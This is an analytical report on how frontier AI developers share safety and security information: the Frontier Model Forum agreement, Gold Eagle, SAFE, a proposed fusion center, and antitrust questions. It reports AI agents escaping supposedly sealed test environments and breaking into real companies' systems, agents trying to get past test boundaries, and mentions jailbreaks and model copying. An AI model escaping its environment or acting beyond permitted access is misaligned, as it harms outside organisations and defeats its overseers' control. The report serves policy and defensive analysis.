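The forum first tested the idea with information that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the forum notified researchers at the other firms. This showed that the forum could reach the right people, but it didn't show that the firms would share confidential information with one another.

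The agreement covers three categories of information. The table gives an invented example of each and the likely cost to the sender.

| Category | What it covers | Example | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) or poisoned training data | A role-playing prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus | Admitting that its safeguards failed |
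| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | A fake job offer sent to engineers who can copy the model's files | Little, if the attempt failed |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons or acting without human control | An unreleased model that can break into a company's network unaided | Showing rivals how far its research has got |

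The fake job offer is the kind of thing a bank reports to FS-ISAC. The last category has no real equivalent in banking, because banks tell their center what criminals did rather than what their own unreleased products can do.

### What happens to a shared jailbreak

Suppose a tester at one developer discovers the role-playing prompt. Her company can send it to the other five, whose staff can try it on their own models the same day. If it works there too, they can strengthen their safeguards before someone malicious finds it.

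Recipients may use shared information only for purposes related to safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, detecting attackers, planning for incidents and training a model to correct a known safety gap. For example, a company that receives a prompt seeking dangerous biological information could use it to train its model to refuse such requests, but not to make the model better at biology.

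This limit is easier to apply to a jailbreak than to a dangerous capability. If one company reports that its model can break into networks, a rival may build a test to see whether its own model can too. That is a permitted use, but the rival's engineers also learn from the result whether they are behind. FS-ISAC's rule on internal use is hard to enforce for a similar reason.

Sharing is voluntary, and the forum's public accounts of the agreement mention no minimum contribution and no penalty for failing to share. A company could therefore benefit from others' information without contributing its own, although the forum has only six members, so the others would probably notice sooner than they would at a center with thousands.

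The forum has described only in general terms how information passes between companies. It says it built a legal and technical system that protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. In its announcements, it doesn't say whether its own staff check each report, whether a sender can stay anonymous or how soon the other companies receive a warning. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed description could help an attacker steal a collection of working jailbreaks. But FS-ISAC publishes its operating rules without describing its defenses, and the forum could probably do the same.

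### Results reported by the forum itself

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no example of one member revealing a dangerous capability to another, which is probably the hardest kind of report for companies to send.

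The forum also used the agreement to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, and to build data sets for testing how models answer them. For example, a question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. Shared data sets let companies compare their models' answers to the same questions.

In its May brief, the forum called the first year's results "promising" and said that shared information had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across member firms. This is believable because a company that receives a jailbreak can test it within minutes. But the forum is judging its own work, and the companies that support it benefit from appearing to cooperate on safety.

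Neither document gives the number of items shared, the number of companies that contributed or the time from discovery to warning. The statement that members had shared information would be true even if only two of the six companies had contributed. RH-ISAC, the retail center, publishes little detail, but even it reports the percentage of its members that contribute.

The forum could publish useful totals without giving away secrets such as whose models had failed. It might report that members shared 200 jailbreaks in a year, that 60 of them worked on at least one other company's model, and that the companies blocked 45 of those within a week. Readers would know that the exchange had found 60 weaknesses that might otherwise have remained, and that 15 were still not blocked after a week.

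The forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It still had six members in June.

### Why the forum separates sharing from reporting

The May brief argues that people confuse three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which everyone can give and receive. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage.

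Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks with software tools, and the agent tries and fails to leave its test environment. The brief would treat this near miss as information to share voluntarily. If the agent gets out and damages another company's servers, the developer may have to report it to a government body. Separately from reporting, the developer also has to shut the agent down and help the other company recover.

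The Frontier Model Forum stated that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting in its slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, held two days after the brief appeared.

The brief justifies this separation by arguing that lawyers would limit what their companies told one another if sharing a near miss could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. The worry is reasonable, since the carriers that founded C2 ISAC said much the same about sharing with officials present.

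The brief also recommends that governments define reportable incidents narrowly and set deadlines that allow for thorough analysis. The forum's members have an interest in both recommendations because they are the companies that would have to report. Narrow definitions would mean fewer disclosures, and long deadlines would mean later ones. A regulator could get early disclosure and still allow time for analysis by requiring a short notice within a day or two and a full explanation a month later.

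### The forum's advice to Congress

In testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He counted the forum's agreement among those channels, along with the ISACs and the voluntary links many developers have with government bodies such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

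Meserole had said he would not advocate specific policies, and the forum has a rule against lobbying, but his advice would favour the forum over a new competitor. The advice still has some merit, because the forum took a year to settle its agreement and a new body would probably have to repeat much of that work. Companies outside the forum would benefit less from a stronger forum, unless it let them in.

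He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies gave the government voluntarily. He warned against valuing the volume of information over its usefulness. Security analysts in the threat feed studies had the same complaint about sources that sent too many alerts.

### Cooperation against model copying

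The clearest example of rivals using the forum concerns distillation, a way of copying a strong "teacher" model by training a cheaper "student" model on its answers to a great many questions. Developers distill their own models and sometimes allow customers to do so. They call it adversarial distillation when someone does it on a large scale in breach of their terms of service. According to Meserole, the student acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards.

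Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect such attempts. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

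Sharing account data could help developers detect someone copying their models. Suppose three developers each investigate any customer who sends more than a million requests a month. A copier who sends 600,000 to each would avoid investigation. If the developers compare payment details or network addresses and find the same buyer behind all three accounts, they can see that the buyer is sending 1.8 million.

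Developers also risk fairly little by sharing information about copying, because the report describes a customer's misconduct rather than the developer's own mistake, and the copier is not one of the companies receiving it. All of those companies lose sales if a cheap imitation undercuts them. One person told Bloomberg that US officials estimate American developers lose billions of dollars in profit a year to copying, though the officials' calculation is not public. In the ten-member example, such a report would harm the sender little and help the others a lot, so the models would predict this kind of sharing first.

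It is weaker evidence that the same companies would share embarrassing failures. A developer whose agent broke into another company's computers, as happened in 2026, would have to describe its own carelessness to its competitors. The forum could show whether companies share such failures by publishing how many reports it receives in each category.

Even the sharing about copiers was limited, which Bloomberg's sources blamed on uncertainty over what antitrust law allows. Three competitors that compare customers and then refuse to serve the same one could appear to be organising a boycott, which FS-ISAC's rules forbid. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act may not settle the matter, because the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. It is unclear how much distillation falls under that exclusion.

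The forum's agreement covers risks to public safety and national security, and a copied model without safeguards could create both. But stopping copiers also protects the developers from cheaper competition. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of copying its models this way, but none of the American developers had shown how much of China's progress depended on such copying.

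The problem continued into September. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) noted that developers may be able to stop direct copying fairly easily but have more trouble when copiers buy other people's conversations with a model. Such buyers don't need their own accounts, so a shared list of suspicious accounts would not reveal them.

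### The federal center that has not opened

Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security was to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director to create an AI-ISAC. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It was meant to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so its members might include hospitals and power companies that use AI as well as the companies that develop it.

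Seven months later, the government had not settled how the center would work. Nick Andersen of CISA said on 3 February 2026 that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already did, and to get the center right so that the industry would not feel it had to set up a parallel group later. The center does not appear to have launched since.

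### Gold Eagle: flaws that AI finds in other software

The government moved faster on Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse. Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July. It deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, whereas the forum's agreement covers flaws in AI models.

AI models can now find such flaws faster than people can fix them. If 20 companies scan the same free program with AI and all find the same bug, the volunteers who maintain the program could have to check 20 separate reports. Gold Eagle is meant to spare them this work by confirming that the bug is real and merging the reports. It is also meant to decide how urgent the bug is and help distribute a fix. An official told CNN that the aim was to stop people wasting resources by scanning for or fixing the same flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI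 cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

Participation in the Gold Eagle initiative is voluntary and does not replace reporting actual attacks, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The White House did not name the participants, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) expected Anthropic to be one of them. The White House's release mentions open-source software groups. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said developers of open-source AI models were also involved, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

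Accounts also differ on who runs Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the Treasury would manage it, but SC Media found that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A company would want to know both before reporting an unpatched flaw.

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. The most useful figure would be how many flaws software makers fixed sooner because of Gold Eagle. A count of reports received could rise simply because AI was finding more bugs.

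### SAFE: a proposal to share near misses

Andersen had hoped the industry would not need to propose a body of its own, but it soon did. On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia, published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. They would notify anyone affected and study together what went wrong, looking at the model, its tools, its monitoring and the people in charge.

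SAFE would fill a gap in the forum's agreement. An AI agent's attempt to leave its test environment might count as a capability of concern, because that category includes acting autonomously. But other developers also need to know which wrong setting almost let the agent out, and a developer's own mistake does not clearly fit any of the agreement's three categories.

SAFE might also publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings, so a small company could benefit without seeing the original reports. The forum limits its exchange to members, although it wants to release some of the resulting resources. Under SAFE's draft, governance would be independent and no single vendor would control the findings. In August, SAFE was still a draft, with an open request for proposals on how to develop it, so it had no record to judge.

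### From September to December 2026

In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies were also planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). A standards body would tell developers what precautions to take, but it might not pass warnings between them.

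On 12 November, members of Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, CNA reported. They also considered how to encourage infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which has the most experience working with those companies, had been missing from public discussion of the task force.

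In early December, developers agreed with the government to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Auditors might find problems that other developers should know about, but they could tell those developers only if their contracts allowed it.

The best public evidence that developers share a sensitive discovery came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency said leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft then joined three other technology companies in supporting the government's advice to move to stronger encryption, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Matthew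 Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, one of the other three, said his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details.

This is stronger evidence than the forum's progress reports because two recipients, a government agency and an outside company, confirmed that they had received information. It doesn't show that the forum was involved, and Cloudflare is not a member. Like the reports about copiers, the disclosure had little downside for the sender. It wasn't embarrassing, since Anthropic had said days earlier that its models had found a new theoretical method of attacking encryption, which advertises what those models can do.

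The table compares the forum's agreement with the newer channels and proposals.

| Channel | Members | Content | Funder | Government role | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement, March 2025 | Six frontier AI developers | Flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities; also copying attempts | Industry | None in the exchange between members | General claims of improvement, no figures |
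| Federal AI-ISAC, called for in July 2025 | Undecided | AI security threats to critical infrastructure | Undecided | Homeland Security to set it up with two other bodies | None; undecided in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | AI developers, software groups and infrastructure companies, mostly unnamed | Software flaws that AI finds | Federal government, from existing resources | Treasury manages it with CISA and the Defense Department | Reports coming in at launch, no figures |
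| SAFE, proposed in August 2026 | Undecided; more than 120 organisations in the alliance behind it | AI security incidents and near misses | Not announced | None in the draft principles | None; still a proposal in August |
| Federal task force talks, November 2026 | Government advisers | Possible standards for reporting incidents and sharing information | Federal government | Runs the talks | None; no standards announced at the talks |

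## Whether a sector center could serve frontier AI developers

Members of a center share most readily when the same outsiders attack all of them, when recipients can act on a warning, and when the warning is worth little to a competitor. The center also needs enough members to pool what they see, a way to notice when members withhold information, legal protection for those who share, and independence from anyone who could punish them. Frontier AI developers meet most of these conditions for information about attacks on their own systems. The conditions are harder to meet for information about their models' dangerous capabilities and the harm the models do.

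| Condition | Attacks on developers | Dangerous capabilities | Harmful acts by their own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common outside attacker | Yes, thieves and copiers | Partly, anyone who might misuse a model | No |
| Recipients can act | Often the same day | Yes, by testing their own models | Yes if the cause was a faulty setup, less so if it was the model's behaviour |
| Low commercial value | Yes | No, at least before release | Yes, but embarrassing |
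| Enough members to pool | Probably | Many who need the warning are outsiders | Yes, if they share tools or contractors |
| Detectable withholding | Sometimes | Usually only after release | Sometimes, through contractors, outside testers or the press |
| Legal cover | Fairly good while the 2015 Act lasts | Doubtful | Weak |
| Distance from enforcement | Easy to arrange | Hard if officials can withdraw a model | Hard while regulators are investigating |

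### Attacks on developers

A thief who wants a leading model's files has only a few companies to target, so engineers at one developer may get a fake job offer a week after engineers at another do. If the first company to be targeted shares a warning, the others can search their mail and alert their staff the same day. The warning would reveal almost nothing to rivals about that company's models. Developers could probably share some of these warnings through the existing information technology center, since fake job offers are not unique to AI.

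Six members are enough to make at least one report likely when an attack reaches all of them. If each had only a one-in-four chance of reporting it, like the banks in the earlier example, the chance of at least one report would be 82 percent. Well-staffed security teams should do better, and if each had a one-in-two chance, that chance would rise to 98 percent.

Some suspected attackers, such as the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying its models, train advanced models themselves. A center open to every developer would send these companies its warnings about copying. But a center that excluded them couldn't easily tell them about a jailbreak that also works on their models, and someone who wants help with a dangerous virus could then use those models instead.

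### Dangerous capabilities

Suppose a developer finds in March that its unreleased model, planned for release in June, can break into a company's network unaided. If it tells the other five developers immediately, they have three months to check their own models. But they also learn what it will be selling in June and, worse, that a model with this capability can be built, which may be the most useful information for their research teams.

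The law is also less helpful here. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment as closer to anticompetitive conduct than exchanges about threats are.

A developer could share its test and withhold its model's score. The other members would still learn what it was worried about. A neutral body could also collect the results and alert members only when two models had passed the same danger level. With six members, this arrangement would hide less than it seems to, because each developer already has a fair idea of who is ahead.

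Supporters can also say that the secret won't last, since developers advertise what their models can do when they release them. The commercial cost is therefore temporary, but so is the benefit of a private warning, because the other developers could read the announcement after June.

Hospitals and software companies may need early warning about a new model more than AI developers do, because they have to fix their own security weaknesses before criminals get a model that can find them. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos 5 model and gave defenders controlled access to it through a collaboration called Project Glasswing. A center whose only members were AI developers would have left those defenders out.

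### A fusion center for classified threats

Hersman proposes a different kind of body, an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and industry staff with security clearances would exchange classified information. Its priority would be chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. She argues that organisations already share a good deal of information about cyberattacks but have no established channel for information about biological misuse of AI.

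A sector center could help AI developers and intelligence agencies combine what they know. In a hypothetical case, an agency learns that a foreign weapons program is using chatbots, but it doesn't know which accounts. A developer sees an account asking odd questions about a virus, but the customer could be a graduate student. Neither can do much alone. If cleared staff from both sides could compare what they knew, the developer might identify the account and the agency might learn what the program was trying to make. Another developer's logs could help, but they could not replace the agency's information.

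Hersman would keep the Frontier Model Forum and the ISACs for unclassified work. She says existing bodies lack the legal authority, secure computers and cleared staff to handle classified work.

The main difficulty is trust, as Hersman recognises. On 12 June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman thinks the episode shows the need for a standing body, because the two sides had no shared set of facts and improvised the rules.

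A developer's lawyer could draw the opposite lesson, that telling officials about jailbreaks is risky if they can withdraw a product because of one. A rule like the one that separates E-ISAC's analysts from NERC's auditors would make small violations safer to report, but officials could hardly ignore a report that a model was helping someone build a weapon. The fusion center therefore looks more promising for sharing information about foreign attackers than for developers' reports on flaws in their own models.

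### Harmful acts by a developer's own models

When a developer's agent breaks into another company's computers, there is no outside attacker for the members to unite against. Other members may also find a report of the incident hard to use. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that agents' failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". A bank can block a malicious address once it is warned, but a developer that learns a rival's agent ignored the limits of a test can't block the same tendency in its own model. The tendency also may not appear the next time someone tests for it.

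Krell still supports SAFE, the proposed exchange for incidents and near misses, and he expects near misses to be its most valuable content. An agent that tries to get past a boundary and fails never makes the news, but other companies with similar agents could watch for the same pattern. Many failures also involve something an engineer can fix quickly, such as an open network connection that can be closed in an afternoon, even though improving the model's judgement may take months.

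A developer that reports a problem with its own model is also admitting to it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents, according to Pardesi and Dey's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later began investigating several leading AI companies, and in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expected it to compel testimony and documents. A lawyer who anticipated such demands would want the company's engineers to put as little as possible in writing.

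Reporting an incident adds fairly little legal risk when the incident will come out anyway. Investigators can demand the developer's logs whether or not it has told anyone, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what their models had done. But without a report of a near miss, nobody outside the company would know to ask for the logs. A careful lawyer would therefore be quickest to stop near-miss reports, which are the ones Krell values most. Congress could reduce the problem by barring the use of a near-miss report as evidence against its sender, while leaving investigators free to demand the logs.

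### Few members and shared suppliers

Supporters of a center can point out that frontier developers are few and will be dealing with one another for years, so free-riding is harder to hide and hurts the free-rider more in the long run. Outside testers may also find and disclose a failure that a member withholds. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in early August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations.

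A drawback of having few members is that each developer learns from only five others, compared with nine in the ten-member example. With the same payoffs, six developers would have to catch a member that withholds information about 23 percent of the time to sustain sharing as easily as ten members do at 10 percent. That detection rate seems achievable when a supplier or tester also knows about the incident, but less so for a capability that only the developer has tested.

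Perhaps the supporters' best argument for a center is that developers share suppliers. If several developers rely on the same contractor, a mistake by that contractor can affect all of them, and the first to notice can warn the rest. This happened in 2026.

### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, a security company, tested the hacking abilities of several developers' models. The test environments were supposed to be sealed, but some had a live internet connection by mistake, and models got into the systems of real organisations. The dates in the table come mainly from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Pardesi and Dey, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

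| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| April | Earliest of Anthropic's incidents | Nobody, by Anthropic's account |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | Nobody, as far as the public accounts show |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, which had a different cause | The public learns of OpenAI's incident only |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its test records and stops its cyber tests | Anthropic sees the first signs |
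| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three of its incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations | Irregular and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the other developers | Google and, according to Irregular, all the other developers concerned |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account | The public |
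| 5 August | Meta discloses an incident | The public |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a Wall Street Journal report | The public |

Hindustan Times linked Irregular to OpenAI's incident as well. But Pardesi and Dey reported that OpenAI's agent had escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so closing the open connection in Irregular's tests would not have prevented that escape.

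TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggested Google's case might be the earliest, but Anthropic dates its own first case to April.

An earlier warning could have helped only if someone had known enough to give one. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, and that the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Google said it heard from Irregular in late July. These are the companies' own accounts, and anyone who had known earlier would have a reason not to say so. Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

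If the accounts are right, no center could have prevented the break-ins of April and May by passing on a warning, because the evidence was in test records that nobody had examined closely enough. Anthropic found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, so someone who read the records of 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding a harmful one.

The first incident went unnoticed for between 12 and 16 weeks. Anthropic then took three days to tell Irregular, and Irregular told the other developers by the end of July. A center that passed on the news instantly would have saved a week at most. Google's incidents were already two months old by then. TechRadar dated the other developers' incidents to early July. If that is right for Meta, a warning on 24 July would have come too late for it too.

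A center might have done more good by prompting developers to look for problems of their own. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which concerned a different fault, and had found all its incidents a day later. This is the best evidence that a developer can act on news of a rival's failure, even without a signature to match. If someone had noticed the open connection in April and shared the news, Google could have checked its own tests before May. But OpenAI's disclosure was public, so the episode doesn't show that developers needed a private channel.

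Irregular could also reach several developers without a center, because they were its customers. A center would still help developers that use other contractors, or whose contractors have promised not to tell one client about another's problems. An Irregular spokesperson said the company was preparing a white paper on running such tests securely, and that paper could reach some of these developers.

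The public learned of the incidents much later than the developers did. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after it heard of them, and only after the newspaper's report. According to TechRadar, Irregular said Google's incidents were the same issue that others had already reported. That is reasonable to an engineer, since one repair fixed them all, but readers of Anthropic's post could not have known that Gemini was involved.

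Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google had told the three companies, and a Google spokesperson told the press that it had also notified authorities. A private center would not have helped the public learn sooner, because its job would have been to inform developers, who already knew.

### The antitrust dispute

Developers disagree about whether they need new legal protection to cooperate. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies do not need to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Business Today wrote that he also reportedly told his staff an industry body would have to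 form without relying on the US government to lead it.

Amodei's essay was mainly about slowing AI development, and the debate that followed often mixed up warning a rival about a threat with agreeing with a rival to release models later. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. As Mondaq explains, they did not give the same assurance about sharing prices, output or strategic plans. Details of a jailbreak resemble the technical information the agencies described, whereas model release dates do not.

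ProMarket, a competition policy publication, argued that an alliance in which AI companies share sensitive information risks violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Both could be right, depending on what the companies discuss.

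On 18 September, subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google sued the four companies, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. The suit shows that customers can sue even if the government sees nothing wrong, although it does not concern threat sharing. If customers brought such a suit, a sharing center's records would be an obvious thing for their lawyers to request.

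Another recent case suggests that sending information through an intermediary is not a complete defense. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly fed nonpublic prices and occupancy figures into the same software. A different appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Las Vegas hotels, so the law is unsettled. An AI center that carried release dates or sales figures could face a comparable claim, though it would be much harder to base such a claim on shared jailbreaks.

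The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about a harder case than information sharing, in which competitors agree to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One doubted that an agency could excuse an agreement that harmed competition because it improved safety, and cited a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers. A center would therefore be legally safer if it could show that its sharing did not restrict competition.

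Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department would challenge a plan. According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a competition lawyer, makes a similar case for using existing routes. Guidance would probably help, because uncertainty about antitrust law has already limited information sharing about model copying, one of the easiest topics to share information on. It would not bind private plaintiffs, but courts might find it persuasive.

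An antitrust exemption would go further. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed one for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It would cover at least part of all three kinds of information. *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the proposal had been added to the annual defense bill but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in 2026, but negotiations continued, and it is uncertain whether a final law will include it.

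Critics worry that an antitrust exemption would protect the largest companies from competition. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to digging a moat, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some smaller technology companies have raised the same concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

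The concern that cooperation among large developers could hurt smaller competitors is strongest for a body that sets standards. If six large developers agreed that no model was safe without a $50 million test, a start-up might never be able to release a competing one. A sharing center would not set such a rule, but it could still put a start-up at a disadvantage if members heard about jailbreaks months before the start-up did. The start-up's model would stay easier to abuse, and customers might conclude that only large developers were safe.

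The center could reduce this advantage by admitting any developer that meets published security requirements, and by releasing defensive advice once members have fixed a flaw. It should also stay separate from the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, because otherwise the same people could discuss jailbreaks and release dates in the same meeting.

### Three possible designs

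The first design is a closed industry group, much like the Frontier Model Forum. The second also includes the government, as Hersman's fusion center would. In the third, developers share voluntarily but must also report serious incidents to an authority. The table compares how each would probably perform.

| | Closed industry club | Center with a government seat | Voluntary sharing with mandatory incident reports |
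|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on developers | Good | Good, with added intelligence on foreign attackers | Good, though the mandate adds little |
| Dangerous capabilities | Poor before release | Useful for classified threats if developers trust it | Little better than the club |
| Harmful acts by models | Depends on goodwill | Lawyers may soften or delay reports | Most likely to bring out serious incidents |
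| In the Irregular case | Warning up to a week sooner | About the same, with officials hearing in July | Officials would hear within days; the public would too if the law required publication |

A members-only center would need no new law, and its members could talk candidly without government officials present. It could start with information about attacks, which developers have the most to gain and the least to lose from sharing. But it couldn't require members to report their own failures, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they did.

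A government seat would bring in information that no developer has, but much depends on which official fills it. Baker Botts noted that Ferguson, whose agency is investigating the developers, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI. Part of the task force's job is to consider how liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. If the task force also ran the exchange, developers would be confiding in a body that one of their investigators helps to lead. The telecommunications carriers grew cautious even with officials who could not fine them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a better choice if it could refuse to pass voluntary reports to enforcement agencies.

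The third design would do the most about harmful acts, because a developer would break the law by keeping a serious one to itself. If the law had given developers 72 hours to report that a model had entered an outside system, Anthropic's report would have been due on 27 July and Google's by about 3 August, more than six weeks before Google's public confirmation. Since Google says it notified authorities anyway, the law would have made a real difference only if it also required the authority to publish a summary or warn other developers.

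Such a law could discourage sharing if every near miss might turn into a formal report, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. Congress could limit mandatory reporting to incidents that affect someone outside the company and leave failed attempts to the voluntary exchange. Developers would then know in advance which conversations could stay private, although they might argue about borderline cases, such as an agent that reached an outside system but changed nothing.

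A developer could still evade the duty by not reading its test records. The law could counter this by requiring developers to check those records for outside access, and by treating a developer that finds and reports its own incident more leniently than one whose incident a newspaper uncovers.
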